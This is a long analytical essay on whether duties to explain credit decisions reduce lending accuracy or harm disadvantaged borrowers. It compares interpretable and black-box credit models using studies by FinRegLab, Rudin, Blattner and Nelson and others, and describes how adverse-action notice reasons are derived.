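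A footnote in the model risk management guidance SR 26-2 describes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, as "not within the scope of this guidance". The agencies said they excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other AI models, including boosted trees. Banks must work out their own controls for the excluded systems, and the agencies plan to request information about them, according to the consultancy CRA's briefing *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

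The exclusion does not affect adverse-action notices. If a bank used a language model to refuse Dana, it would still have to give her specific and accurate reasons. FinRegLab found that banks do not widely use generative AI to decide on loans because they doubt they can manage its risks.

SR 26-2 provides a rough test of the critics' claim because it relaxed supervision but left the notices unchanged. If large banks now adopt much more complex models, supervision was probably a bigger obstacle than the notices. The test is rough because the CFPB's rule on disparate impact took effect three months later and may also push lenders toward more complex models.

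### Whether compliance costs favour large lenders

Much of the work of explaining a complex model costs about the same however many people apply. Suppose a lender must spend $2 million a year to choose an explanation method, test it and document the results, and that before this expense the complex model earns $4 more per application than a simple scorecard. A lender with 5 million applications a year spends 40 cents on each and gains $3.60. A lender with 100,000 applications spends $20 on each and loses $16. The complex model is more profitable only above 500,000 applications a year, so a small lender would sensibly keep its scorecard.

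This pattern has some support. In an announcement of the framework, FinRegLab said that uncertainty about regulation, compliance and technology had affected adoption, particularly among small and mid-sized banks. Bauer and colleagues expect institutions that can run explanation systems on a large scale to have the advantage, again without giving figures. But small lenders also have fewer past loans to learn from and fewer data scientists, so many would use simpler models regardless of the law.

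Small lenders can share the fixed cost by buying a model from a vendor that serves many of them. This works less well when the vendor keeps its methods secret, because the lender is still responsible for the accuracy of its notices. Relying on vendors may also shift market concentration from lenders to vendors. In the 2024 UK survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier.

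### What it would take to measure the effect

None of these sources (FinRegLab's framework, the SAFE letter and the surveys) isolates the effect of an explanation mandate on lenders' choice of models, because none compares similar lenders with and without a mandate. That comparison is hard to make in the United States, where every consumer creditor has been required to give reasons for adverse decisions for about fifty years.

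A regulator introducing a fuller duty could measure its effect. It might require lenders to tell rejected applicants by letter how far they fell short, and randomly select some lenders to start two years before the rest. Every lender would submit its model before the announcement and again two years later. The regulator would then compare how the two groups' models had changed in number of variables, constraints, approval rate, and accuracy on a common set of past applications. Both groups would face the same economy and supervisors, so any systematic difference would be due to the new duty.

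The trial would need many lenders, because each one chooses a model only occasionally. If 20% of lenders simplified their models without the duty and 30% did so with it, the regulator would need about 290 lenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lenders in the later group might also simplify their models before the duty applied to them, in anticipation of it, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

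A cheaper approach would be to ask each lender to build a second model from the same data, as if it had no duty to explain its decisions. Comparing the two models would give an estimate of how the duty had changed the lender's model. Large banks already build extra models for comparison, so they would know the method. However, developers might put less effort into a model they knew would never be used.

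## How much accuracy an explainable credit model gives up

Lenders may lose no accuracy by simplifying their models to make them explainable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls this trade-off a myth, has made the fullest case for this view. If she is right, even a law that banned black-box models from lending would do borrowers little harm.

### Why a simple model might predict as well

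In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that neural networks and boosted trees often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the data are tables of meaningful, well-prepared variables, such as missed payments and card limits. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On records from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS.

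A longer questionnaire also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A test on clean data would not show any accuracy the complex model loses to these mistakes.

Making a model readable can also make it more accurate. Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's power grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came when engineers used a readable model to find faults in the data and helped correct them. Benchmarks normally hold the data fixed, so they don't measure these gains.

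Her explanation for why good simple models should exist starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If L(f) is the error of a model f, and f* is the most accurate model available, the Rashomon set contains every model for which

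L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where ε is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, because simple functions can often closely approximate complicated ones.

The set of models that are nearly as good as the best tends to be large when outcomes are partly random. Whether a borrower repays depends on things no credit file contains, such as whether she loses her job next year. Suppose borrowers in one group have a 5% chance of defaulting and those in another have a 6% chance, and the lender has records of 200 past borrowers from each. About three times in ten, the safer group will show more defaults by chance. A model detailed enough to reflect such small differences will often rank the groups in the wrong order. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that analysts respond to this randomness by choosing from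 a simpler class of models, and that a larger share of the models in that class are then nearly as good as the best.

This makes an accurate simple model likely but does not guarantee one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which sets out the same theory, acknowledges that it is easy to construct cases where the Rashomon set is tiny. Finding the simple model can also take heavy computation and expertise, which Rudin accepts many organisations lack. Nor does the theory specify how large ε, the allowed gap in performance from the best model, should be. In lending, a difference that looks trivial in a table of results can change the outcome of many applications.

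### Interpretable designs for credit

Rudin does not defend every simple model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes plain linear models as too simple for many problems and recommends small, carefully optimised decision trees and additive models. An additive model has the form

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. The curve for card use can fall and then rise again, so the model can treat people who hardly use their cards as riskier than moderate users. A scorecard that awards different points for each band of card use is already a rough version of this. The bank can read off how much each variable contributed to Dana's score, as it can with a scorecard.

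An additive model still can't capture effects that depend on a combination of factors. In the two-split tree that scored Dana at 560, a short history mattered only when card use was heavy. If the four kinds of borrower are equally common, the closest additive model is off by 15 points on every score.

| Borrower | Tree | Additive model | Additive model with one interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light card use, long history | 680 | 695 | 680 |
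| Light card use, short history | 680 | 665 | 680 |
| Heavy card use, long history | 620 | 605 | 620 |
| Heavy card use, short history | 560 | 575 | 560 |

Adding one term corrects this. The model starts everyone at 680, takes off 60 for heavy card use, and another 60 when heavy use is combined with a short history. Both deductions could go into Dana's letter. A person can follow a model with a handful of these combined terms, but not one with hundreds.

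Small trees and lists of rules need a different method. The program searches for the model that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions

so λ sets an explicit price on simplicity. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a condition only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Older programs add one split at a time and never look for the best tree overall, so Rudin does not count their poor results against trees in general. Another approach, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes, keeps an interpretable model as the base and adds a more flexible component on top.

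The most direct evidence for Rudin's view in lending comes from a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the contest data. Her account covers only one dataset, and she was a member of a prize-winning team.

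### Regression against boosted trees on US credit files

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a much larger FinRegLab study supported by JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, found a clear gap between regression and boosted trees. It did not test additive models. The study used the records of 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. The models predicted who would default within 12 months, which usually meant falling at least 90 days behind. The researchers tested them on 107,789 people who opened accounts in three months held back for testing.

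The researchers built the regression much as a bank would, dividing borrowers into five segments, picking a small number of variables for each, and adjusting by hand for curved relationships. They let the boosted-tree model use every eligible variable from the credit bureau and set no limits meant to make it easier to explain. It ended up with 1,414 trees.

The regression had an AUC of 0.8653 and the trees 0.8831, which is about 2% higher. Out of 10,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the regression would put 1,347 in the wrong order and the trees 1,169, which is 13% fewer.

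Zhao and Cochran then simulated lenders that approve everyone whose predicted risk of default is below a cutoff, weighting the results to represent all new US borrowers.

| Highest risk accepted | Applicants approved, regression | Applicants approved, trees | Defaulters approved, regression | Defaulters approved, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (mainstream lenders) | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
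| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% (subprime lenders) | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

At the 3% cutoff, the approval rate was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the regression, which amounts to 3.8% more approvals (FinRegLab's summary rounds this to 4%). At the 7% cutoff, approvals barely changed, but the lender made fewer loans to people who would default.

The trees ranked borrowers better in every group the study examined, including both racial groups, but the extra approvals were unevenly spread.

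| Group | AUC, regression | AUC, trees | Approved at 3%, regression | Approved at 3%, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent serious credit trouble | 0.729 | 0.758 | 8.5% | 13.1% |
| Older serious credit trouble | 0.766 | 0.806 | 48.2% | 54.6% |
| No serious credit trouble | 0.833 | 0.857 | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Low or moderate income | 0.818 | 0.843 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| Middle or upper income | 0.867 | 0.884 | 69.9% | 72.3% |

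Almost all of the additional approvals went to people with past credit trouble. This is probably because a missed payment on file can reflect anything from a single bad month to chronic debt, and the trees distinguish these cases better.

The sample limits how far these figures apply. Everyone in it had a bank account and had already obtained credit, and prime borrowers were over-represented. Only about 3,000 people had a score based on two or fewer accounts, too few for reliable results on thin-file borrowers. The test months also fell in the same year as the months used to build the models, so the study could not show how well either model would perform in a recession.

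The study also did not separate how much of the gap came from the trees' more flexible form and how much came from their many additional variables. Blattner and colleagues separated the two effects on other credit files and found that the extra variables accounted for most of their complex model's advantage.

Another of the study's comparisons matters for small lenders, which often buy a ready-made credit score. When Zhao and Cochran gave both methods a standard score and bank-account records instead of the detailed credit file, the trees' advantage in AUC shrank to 0.0019. At the 3% cutoff, the trees approved slightly fewer people than the regression. A lender using those data would lose very little accuracy by keeping the regression.

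### Newer benchmarks

Other tests have found larger gaps. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* uses a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods as its baseline. According to the paper, the benchmark found gains of three to five AUC points (0.03 to 0.05) for methods such as boosted trees, which combine many simpler models.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network already trained on a vast number of other tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives it data on past borrowers and how their loans turned out, and it predicts the outcome for new applicants without further training. Its average AUC was 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree program. Further experiments on some of the larger datasets included logistic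 regression.

| Test | Regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 750 past loans | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

In the second row, CatBoost beats regression by 0.054, three times the gap in the FinRegLab study. The datasets differ, but so does the care taken with the regression. Baesens and colleagues used default settings, whereas Zhao and Cochran divided borrowers into segments and reshaped variables by hand. Some of the accuracy loss attributed to interpretability in a benchmark may therefore come from a hastily built scorecard.

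The results count against one claim in Rudin's 2025 essay. She wrote that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language but had not "made a dent" in many problems with noisy outcomes, and could not. Loan default is such a problem, and a neural network now performs best on it, though by a small margin. The results do not refute her central claim, because Baesens and colleagues did not test additive models or optimised trees. They cite several studies in which interpretable designs lost little accuracy.

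Small lenders may have the most to gain from the new models. For a lender with 750 past loans, the AUC of regression is only 0.004 lower than that of boosted trees, and 0.027 lower than that of TabPFN-3. But TabPFN-3 is also harder to explain, because each prediction depends on the past borrowers whose data the lender supplies as well as on the applicant. Baesens and colleagues ask whether feature attributions would stay the same if the lender supplied data on different borrowers.

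Regression's average predicted default rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, while TabPFN-3's was 1.4 points too low and CatBoost's was 1.3 points too high. A lender with a 3% cutoff would have to correct for errors of that size before using TabPFN-3 or CatBoost.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much AUC boosted trees lose when some variables are allowed to move the prediction in only one direction, a constraint that some lenders use to simplify their notices. The average loss was 0.1% and 0.2% on two large sets of consumer loans, 1.1% on a set of Taiwanese credit cards, and 2.4% on a set of Polish company bankruptcies, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 variables. The consumer loan sets had only eight and ten variables, so a bank whose model uses hundreds might lose more.

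### What a duty to explain would cost

FinRegLab estimates that its result amounts to roughly two million additional credit card accounts. US lenders opened about 55 million new card accounts in 2023 at cutoffs similar to the 3% one, and 4% of that is 2.2 million, or 2.1 million using the unrounded 3.8%. The same 4% of 3.8 million new mortgages is 152,000.

These figures indicate the rough scale but are probably too high as forecasts. They are calculated as if every lender still used regression, although some have already switched. They also don't account for people who are refused by one lender and then get a card from another.

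US law lets a lender use boosted trees and take its reasons from a post-hoc explanation, so borrowers would lose the full gain from these models only if a duty to explain forced lenders back to regression. The table roughly estimates the loss under different responses to such a duty, assuming that lost approvals rise in proportion to lost AUC.

| How the lender complies | AUC lost | Card accounts lost a year |
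|---|---|---|
| Keeps the trees and explains them afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Adds one-directional constraints, at a cost of 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.2 million |
| Adds one-directional constraints, at a cost of 1.1% | 0.010 | 1.1 million |
| Returns to regression | 0.018 | 2.1 million |

The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how good an explanation the law demands. A mandate that accepts post-hoc explanations would reduce accuracy very little, if at all. Rudin rejects such explanations, as do Babic and Cohen, but anyone who does so has to say what lenders should use instead. If additive models match boosted trees on full US credit files, as they did in the FICO contest, a mandate that rules out post-hoc explanations would also sacrifice little accuracy. If they do no better than regression, it could mean up to two million fewer accounts a year. None of these benchmarks tested an additive model on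 such files.

Rudin has proposed two rules. The first would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule could still reduce accuracy, because a regulator would have to decide what counts as equal, which is the question of ε again. If the regulator allowed a difference in AUC of 0.02, FinRegLab's regression would count as equal to the trees, and the rule could deprive borrowers of the full two million accounts. If the regulator allowed only 0.01, lenders could keep the trees unless someone built a better interpretable model.

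Rudin's weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would supply the missing comparison for lenders, but a lender that preferred its black box would have little reason to work hard on an interpretable model. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage organisations from reporting unfair comparisons.

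### Better data or a better model

A lender confined to a simple model could try to make up for the lost accuracy with better data. Zhao and Cochran tested this by adding bank-account records, which show income, spending and savings that a credit report leaves out. They turned the records into 1,976 possible variables, such as the number of days with a negative balance, and tried to define them so that a lender could verify and justify them in an adverse-action notice.

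Adding bank records raised the regression's AUC by 0.0029, about a sixth of the gain from switching to boosted trees without them. At the 3% cutoff, bank records raised approvals by 0.5 percentage points, boosted trees by 2.5, and the two together by 3.0. Bank records helped more when the regression started from a standard credit score, raising approvals by one percentage point. So for people who already have a substantial credit file, adding bank records to the regression achieved only part of the gain from switching to boosted trees.

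The study could not measure people with little or no credit history. The comparison would probably look different for them, because no model can find patterns in missing credit records. The study cites a CFPB estimate that 32 million US adults, or 12.5%, had no credit score in 2020, and a survey in which 6.4% of adults had no bank account. Even if everyone without an account also lacked a score, roughly 16 million people would have no credit score but would have bank records that lenders could assess.

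For people without credit histories, the choice of model may matter less than whether the lender looks at their bank records at all. Using bank records alone, the study's regression reached an AUC of 0.782 and its boosted trees 0.799, although both figures come from people who did have credit histories.

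## Who loses when a credit model is made simpler

Critics of explanation duties claim that a simpler model's extra errors do the most harm to people who are already worse off. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems do not settle whether this is true in lending, because lenders may not use race to score applicants, so the claim needs evidence from actual loans. That evidence is mixed, partly because harm can mean a less accurate score, a refusal or a higher interest rate, and changing the model can improve one of these outcomes for a group while worsening another.

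### Better predictions have losers too

Suppose a regression gives each of 100 mortgage applicants a 5% chance of default. A more flexible model uses the same records to separate 60 people with a 3% chance from 40 with an 8% chance.

| Flexible model's estimate | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 52 | 8 |
| 8% | 28 | 12 |
| Average for the group | 4.75% | 6% |

A lender that accepts risks up to 4% would refuse everyone if it used the regression. With the flexible model, it would approve 65% of the majority and 40% of the minority, so both groups would gain, but the majority would gain more. A lender that accepts risks up to 6% would approve everyone with the regression, but would refuse 35% of the majority and 60% of the minority with the flexible model. If a lender approves everyone but charges more for higher risk, switching from the regression to the flexible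 model would make minority borrowers pay more on average.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found a similar pattern when they used regression and machine learning to predict default on US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. The researchers also simulated a mortgage market in which lenders set interest rates using each model. Machine learning expanded credit overall but could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups, according to the summary in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026). *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) cites a 2020 draft of the same research as a warning that machine learning can reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. As the example shows, approval rates can rise or fall depending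 on the cutoff.

A flexible model could produce unequal effects in two ways. It might capture real patterns in risk that a regression misses, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Or it might infer a borrower's race from other variables and use race in place of missing information. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the wider gap in interest rates to the real patterns in risk, so removing variables that stand in for race would do little to close it.

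These results count against the claim that simpler models harm minorities as a group, at least on price. But the regression in the example overcharges the eight minority applicants with a 3% risk and undercharges the twelve with an 8% risk. Simplifying the model would therefore help minority applicants on average but hurt the safest borrowers among them.

### Scores are less accurate for minorities whichever model is used

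Blattner and Nelson asked how well credit scores predict default for different groups of mortgage applicants. They used credit files from 2009 to 2017, with race inferred from names and addresses. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, within two years of applying. This is a rough substitute, because among approved applicants, only 35% of those who fell behind on the mortgage had also fallen that far behind on another debt.

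A widely used commercial score, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC of 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. The gap by income was wider, at 0.787 for the poorest quarter and 0.868 for the rest. To test whether a better model would help, Blattner and Nelson built their own from the files of about 365,000 applicants.

| | Regression, 35 variables | Boosted trees, 219 variables |
|---|---|---|
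| AUC, minority | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| AUC, non-minority | 0.835 | 0.887 |
| Average squared error, minority | 0.142 | 0.124 |
| Average squared error, non-minority | 0.088 | 0.077 |

A lender that switched back from the tree-based model to the regression would lose 0.054 of AUC for minority applicants and 0.052 for everyone else. Squared error supports the critics' case somewhat more, rising by 0.018 for minority applicants and 0.011 for others. But minority applicants had larger errors to begin with, so the increase is about 14% for both groups. By either measure, most of the gap between the groups exists under both models.

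Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that simple models make group membership useful for prediction. Blattner and Nelson tested the effect of fitting a separate model for each group. This reduced the squared error for minority applicants from 0.142 to 0.140 with the regression and brought no improvement with the trees. The regression result fits the direction of the theorem, but a lender using this regression would gain very little from knowing an applicant's race. The theorem may matter more for a model with only two or three variables.

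### What is wrong with the data

If the model is not the main cause of the accuracy gap, the credit files must be. The commercial score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine kinds of file by length, past defaults and whether the person had ever had a mortgage. Minority applicants more often had the kinds that predict poorly, and this difference accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap between them and other applicants. The corresponding share for low-income applicants was 53%.

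Thin data is only part of the problem. Minority applicants were much more likely than others to have a short credit file with a serious default on it (24% against 11%), but no more likely to have a short file without any missed payments (14% against 15%). A past default makes the future harder to predict because some people recover and others do not, and a short file contains little information to tell them apart.

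The rest of the gap is harder to explain. It is largest among people who have never missed a payment, so the files are worse at predicting a first default for minority applicants. One possible reason is that minority applicants borrow more from payday lenders, who often do not report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records did not narrow the gap. Another is that their incomes are less stable. If so, longer credit files would not fully solve the problem, because they cannot show a future job loss that leads to default.

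### How an unreliable score leads to a refusal

A lender that knows a score is unreliable should give it less weight and rely more on what it knows about applicants in general. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's estimate of an applicant's risk is

x = (h s + h₀ μ) / (h + h₀)

where s is the risk that the score indicates, μ is the average risk among applicants, h is the precision of the score (higher when its errors are smaller), and h₀ is the precision of the average as a guide to any one person.

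Suppose two applicants each have a score that indicates a 4% risk, the average risk is 10%, and the lender accepts risks up to 6%. If the first applicant's score is four times as precise as the average, the lender estimates her risk at (4 × 4 + 10) / 5 = 5.2% and approves her. If the second applicant's score is only as precise as the average, the lender estimates her risk at (4 + 10) / 2 = 7% and refuses her, because it has less reason to trust her equally good record.

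Blattner and Nelson estimated that the typical error in a credit score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other people. They then simulated what mortgage lenders would do with different information.

| Lender's information | Minority approved | Others approved | Wrongly refused, minority | Wrongly refused, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and everything else, as now | 37.4% | 54.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% |
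| Score alone | 37.4% | 53.6% | 14.0% | 3.9% |
| Everything, with equally precise scores | 45.4% | 54.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

The "wrongly refused" share is the share of refused applicants whom a lender would have approved if it had known their true risk. Equally precise scores would close nearly half of the 17-point approval gap. The paper's summary extends this result to disadvantaged groups in general, but approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points. More precise scores also showed that lenders had been mistakenly approving some low-income applicants who were bad risks.

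The second row of the table is the best evidence here for the critics. A lender that used only the score, ignoring information such as home equity and debt relative to income, would wrongly refuse many more minority applicants but hardly any more of the others. Among refused low-income applicants, the share wrongly refused would rise from 6.2% to 12.6%. Dropping information therefore harms disadvantaged people most, as their scores are less informative, even though the lender would approve as many minority applicants as before.

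The simulation assumes that lenders know how precise scores are for each group. A real lender may not adjust for race, although it can see that a credit file is short. The results for equal precision describe a goal, since nobody yet knows how to make the scores equally precise.

### Changing a few variables or searching many models

Lenders that want to narrow a gap in approvals have traditionally used an explanation of the model to find the variables that contribute most to the gap, then dropped those variables or reduced their weight. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) compared this approach with automated methods that produce many alternative models for the lender to choose from.

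One automated method, joint optimisation, changes what the program is trying to achieve. It looks for the model that minimises

prediction error + λ × disparity between groups

and a larger λ gives a fairer but usually less accurate model. Another, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model to look for disparities in each version of the first and feed the results back into training.

The traditional adjustments made the model less accurate and barely improved fairness. The automated methods improved fairness substantially, with varying effects on accuracy. FinRegLab's chart of the results runs from 0.72 to 0.80 for the adverse impact ratio and from 0.855 to 0.870 for AUC. If a lender approves 60% of non-minority applicants, raising the ratio from 0.72 to 0.80 would raise the minority approval rate from about 43% to 48%. The chart's AUC range of 0.015 is slightly less than boosted trees gained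 over regression in Zhao and Cochran's later study.

The traditional approach of dropping variables probably failed because credit variables overlap. If a lender drops the number of payments that were 60 days late, most of the same information remains in the numbers that were 30 or 90 days late. The model loses some accuracy and the disparity stays. An automated search can instead change hundreds of weights slightly at once.

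The test may have understated how well the traditional approach can work. Blattner and Spiess (2023) report in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the project's technical account, that the credit bureau hid the descriptions of some variables, so the participating companies had less chance to apply their knowledge of lending. An experienced analyst who knew what each variable meant might have made better adjustments.

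Even so, the result shows that a method can correctly identify the principal reasons for Dana's decision and still be a poor guide to making the model fairer. It does not show that fairness requires a black-box model, because a lender could also run joint optimisation on a regression or an additive model. FinRegLab compared search methods, and its comparison leaves open how fair a simple model could be with the better method.

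### Recent evidence on prices and access

A complex model can misjudge whole groups too. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online lender made in 2019. Software made every decision, without using race or gender. If the lender had priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable.

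| Borrowers | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

The lender was charging women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. Over three years, it would earn roughly $130 more on a $10,000 loan to a woman than on the same loan to a man. The lender did not intend to earn less from Black borrowers and men, since its target returns for them were relatively high. It kept its risk scores secret, so Coots and colleagues trained boosted trees on the same variables. They traced the differences in profit to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but fair-lending law forbids it.

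A more accurate model would therefore have lowered rates for women and raised them for Black borrowers. The study did not include a simpler model, so it cannot show whether simplifying the model would have made the errors larger. It does show that group membership can remain relevant to prediction even when the model is very detailed. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theory, group membership would be irrelevant if the model were perfect.

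In the most direct recent comparison of access to loans, by Zhao and Cochran, simplifying the model would have reduced approvals by about the same number per hundred applicants in the lower-income and higher-income groups.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What it compared | Borrowers | Main finding by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuster and colleagues | Regression and machine learning | Mortgages, 2009–2013 | Black and Hispanic borrowers less likely to gain from machine learning |
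| Blattner and Nelson | Regression and boosted trees | Mortgage applicants, 2009–2016 | Similar gains in AUC for minority and other applicants |
| FinRegLab | Ways of reducing disparity | Credit cards, 2009–2017 | Automated search helped minorities more |
| Coots and colleagues | Profit from each group | Personal loans, 2019 | Women overcharged, Black borrowers undercharged |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different outcomes. A model can rank minority applicants more accurately, as Blattner and Nelson found, and thereby identify more of them as high risks who should be charged more, as Fuster and colleagues found. The AUC also doesn't reflect the errors that Coots and colleagues found, because overestimating every woman's risk by the same amount doesn't change how women rank against each other.

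The quality of the simple model also matters. Blattner and Nelson's trees beat their 35-variable regression by about 0.05 in AUC, roughly three times the gap Zhao and Cochran found with a more carefully built regression.

Most of the studies also cover only people who already had loans. Blattner and Nelson included refused applicants, but only those with a credit file. According to FinRegLab, almost 30% of Black and Hispanic adults have too little credit history for the most widely used scoring models, compared with about 16% of white and Asian-American adults.

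### Simplicity, weak data or no fairness constraint

For people in disadvantaged groups who would repay, weak data appears to do the most harm. The accuracy gap between minority and other applicants was about 0.05 with both of Blattner and Nelson's models. In their simulation, making scores equally precise for both groups raised minority approvals by eight percentage points. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, switching from regression to trees raised approvals by about 2.5 points. The studies cover different loans, so the ratio between these increases means little, but the difference is large.

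The lack of a fairness constraint affects the gap in approval rates more than the model's simplicity does. In the credit card test by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, a simple model narrowed the gap, while a complex model under a targeted audit closed it. A fairness constraint changes who gets approved, but it gives the lender no new information about which applicants will repay, so it cannot make up for poor data.

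Simplifying the model contributes least to the gap between groups, provided the lender keeps using the same information. An explanation duty would hurt disadvantaged borrowers most if it discouraged lenders from using new sources, such as bank records, because they were harder to describe in a notice. The harm could also build up over time, because someone whom a lender wrongly refuses cannot show that she would have repaid, so her credit file is still short when she next applies. Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit can reproduce itself in this way. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* criticises earlier research on fairness in credit scoring for considering only the immediate decision and not a refused applicant's chances of later approval.

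## What adverse-action notices have achieved

Weak credit files seem to be a bigger obstacle than simple models for creditworthy people who want to borrow, and adverse-action notices are partly meant to help people find mistakes in their files. Congress created the duty to give reasons in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy analysis, identifies three aims in accounts from the time: to discourage lenders from discriminating, to let applicants spot and correct errors, and to show applicants how lenders saw their finances so they could manage them better. Lenders worried about the work of writing individual explanations and about giving away commercial secrets.

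The three aims of adverse-action notices require different information. Someone looking for a mistake needs to know which entry in her file counted against her. An official looking for discrimination needs to know which factors the model actually used, however odd. An applicant who wants to improve her chances next time may benefit more from general advice, because she may apply to another lender, and the first lender may have changed its model by then.

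### What a notice must contain

Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not say how or why they counted against the applicant. It cannot simply write that her score was too low or that she fell short of its internal standards. If it refused her under a fixed policy, such as a ban on lending to anyone with a past bankruptcy, it must give that as a reason.

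An adverse-action notice can leave out whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low, and whether the late payments it mentions were 30 or 90 days late. Among the government's sample reasons, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" shows an applicant what was wrong, but "length of employment" does not. FinRegLab points out that the law sets no measure or threshold for how accurate the reasons must be.

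### From a score to four reasons

When a model's score led to the refusal, a lender can arrive at the reasons in five steps:

1. Choose a reference, meaning an applicant or group of applicants to compare with the person refused.
2. Divide the gap between the two scores among the model's variables.
3. Combine related variables into factors that an applicant would recognise.
4. Rank the factors by how much they counted against the applicant, and keep about four.
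5. Match each factor to a reason code, a standard phrase that goes into the letter.

Reasonable lenders can make different choices at each step and send different letters. The official interpretation gives two examples of a reference, the average for all applicants and the average for those at or slightly above the passing score. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results. According to FinRegLab, they commonly use the maximum possible score too. The table shows how many points Dana gained or lost on each item of her scorecard under each of these three references, with invented figures for the last two.

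| Item on Dana's record | Against the average applicant | Against applicants just above the 600 cutoff | Against the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments in two years | +20 | +45 | −20 |
| 85% of her card limits in use | −60 | −40 | −95 |
| Oldest account two years old | −35 | −30 | −125 |
| One other recent credit application | 0 | −5 | −40 |
| Total | −75 | −30 | −280 |

Card use is the top reason in two of the columns, and credit history is the top reason in the other. When Dana is compared with the maximum, the recent application also becomes a substantial reason, even though Dana did as well on it as the average applicant.

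Even if the lender compares the applicant only with people who barely passed, the choice of comparison group can change the leading reason for her denial. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and is using 53% of her card limits. When she is compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, her delinquency explains more of the gap than anything else. Card borrowing becomes the leading reason when the sample is narrow passers whose delinquency records are closer to hers, who use 27% of their limits on average. Her record and the model are the same in both comparisons, and a lender could probably defend either one under the official interpretation.

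Shanklin and colleagues argue that a notice should compare the applicant with a reference profile that scores close to the passing mark, because the notice should explain why the lender refused her instead of approving her. They examine a procedure for writing notices, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that allows such a profile. The researchers' illustration, however, used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every variable. A lender that did the same might point an applicant to shortcomings that many approved borrowers share.

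Grouping the variables can change the letter as much as the reference does. Suppose a model adds the following amounts to an applicant's risk score.

| Variable | Added risk |
|---|---|
| Share of card limits in use | 0.50 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.40 |
| Short credit history | 0.35 |
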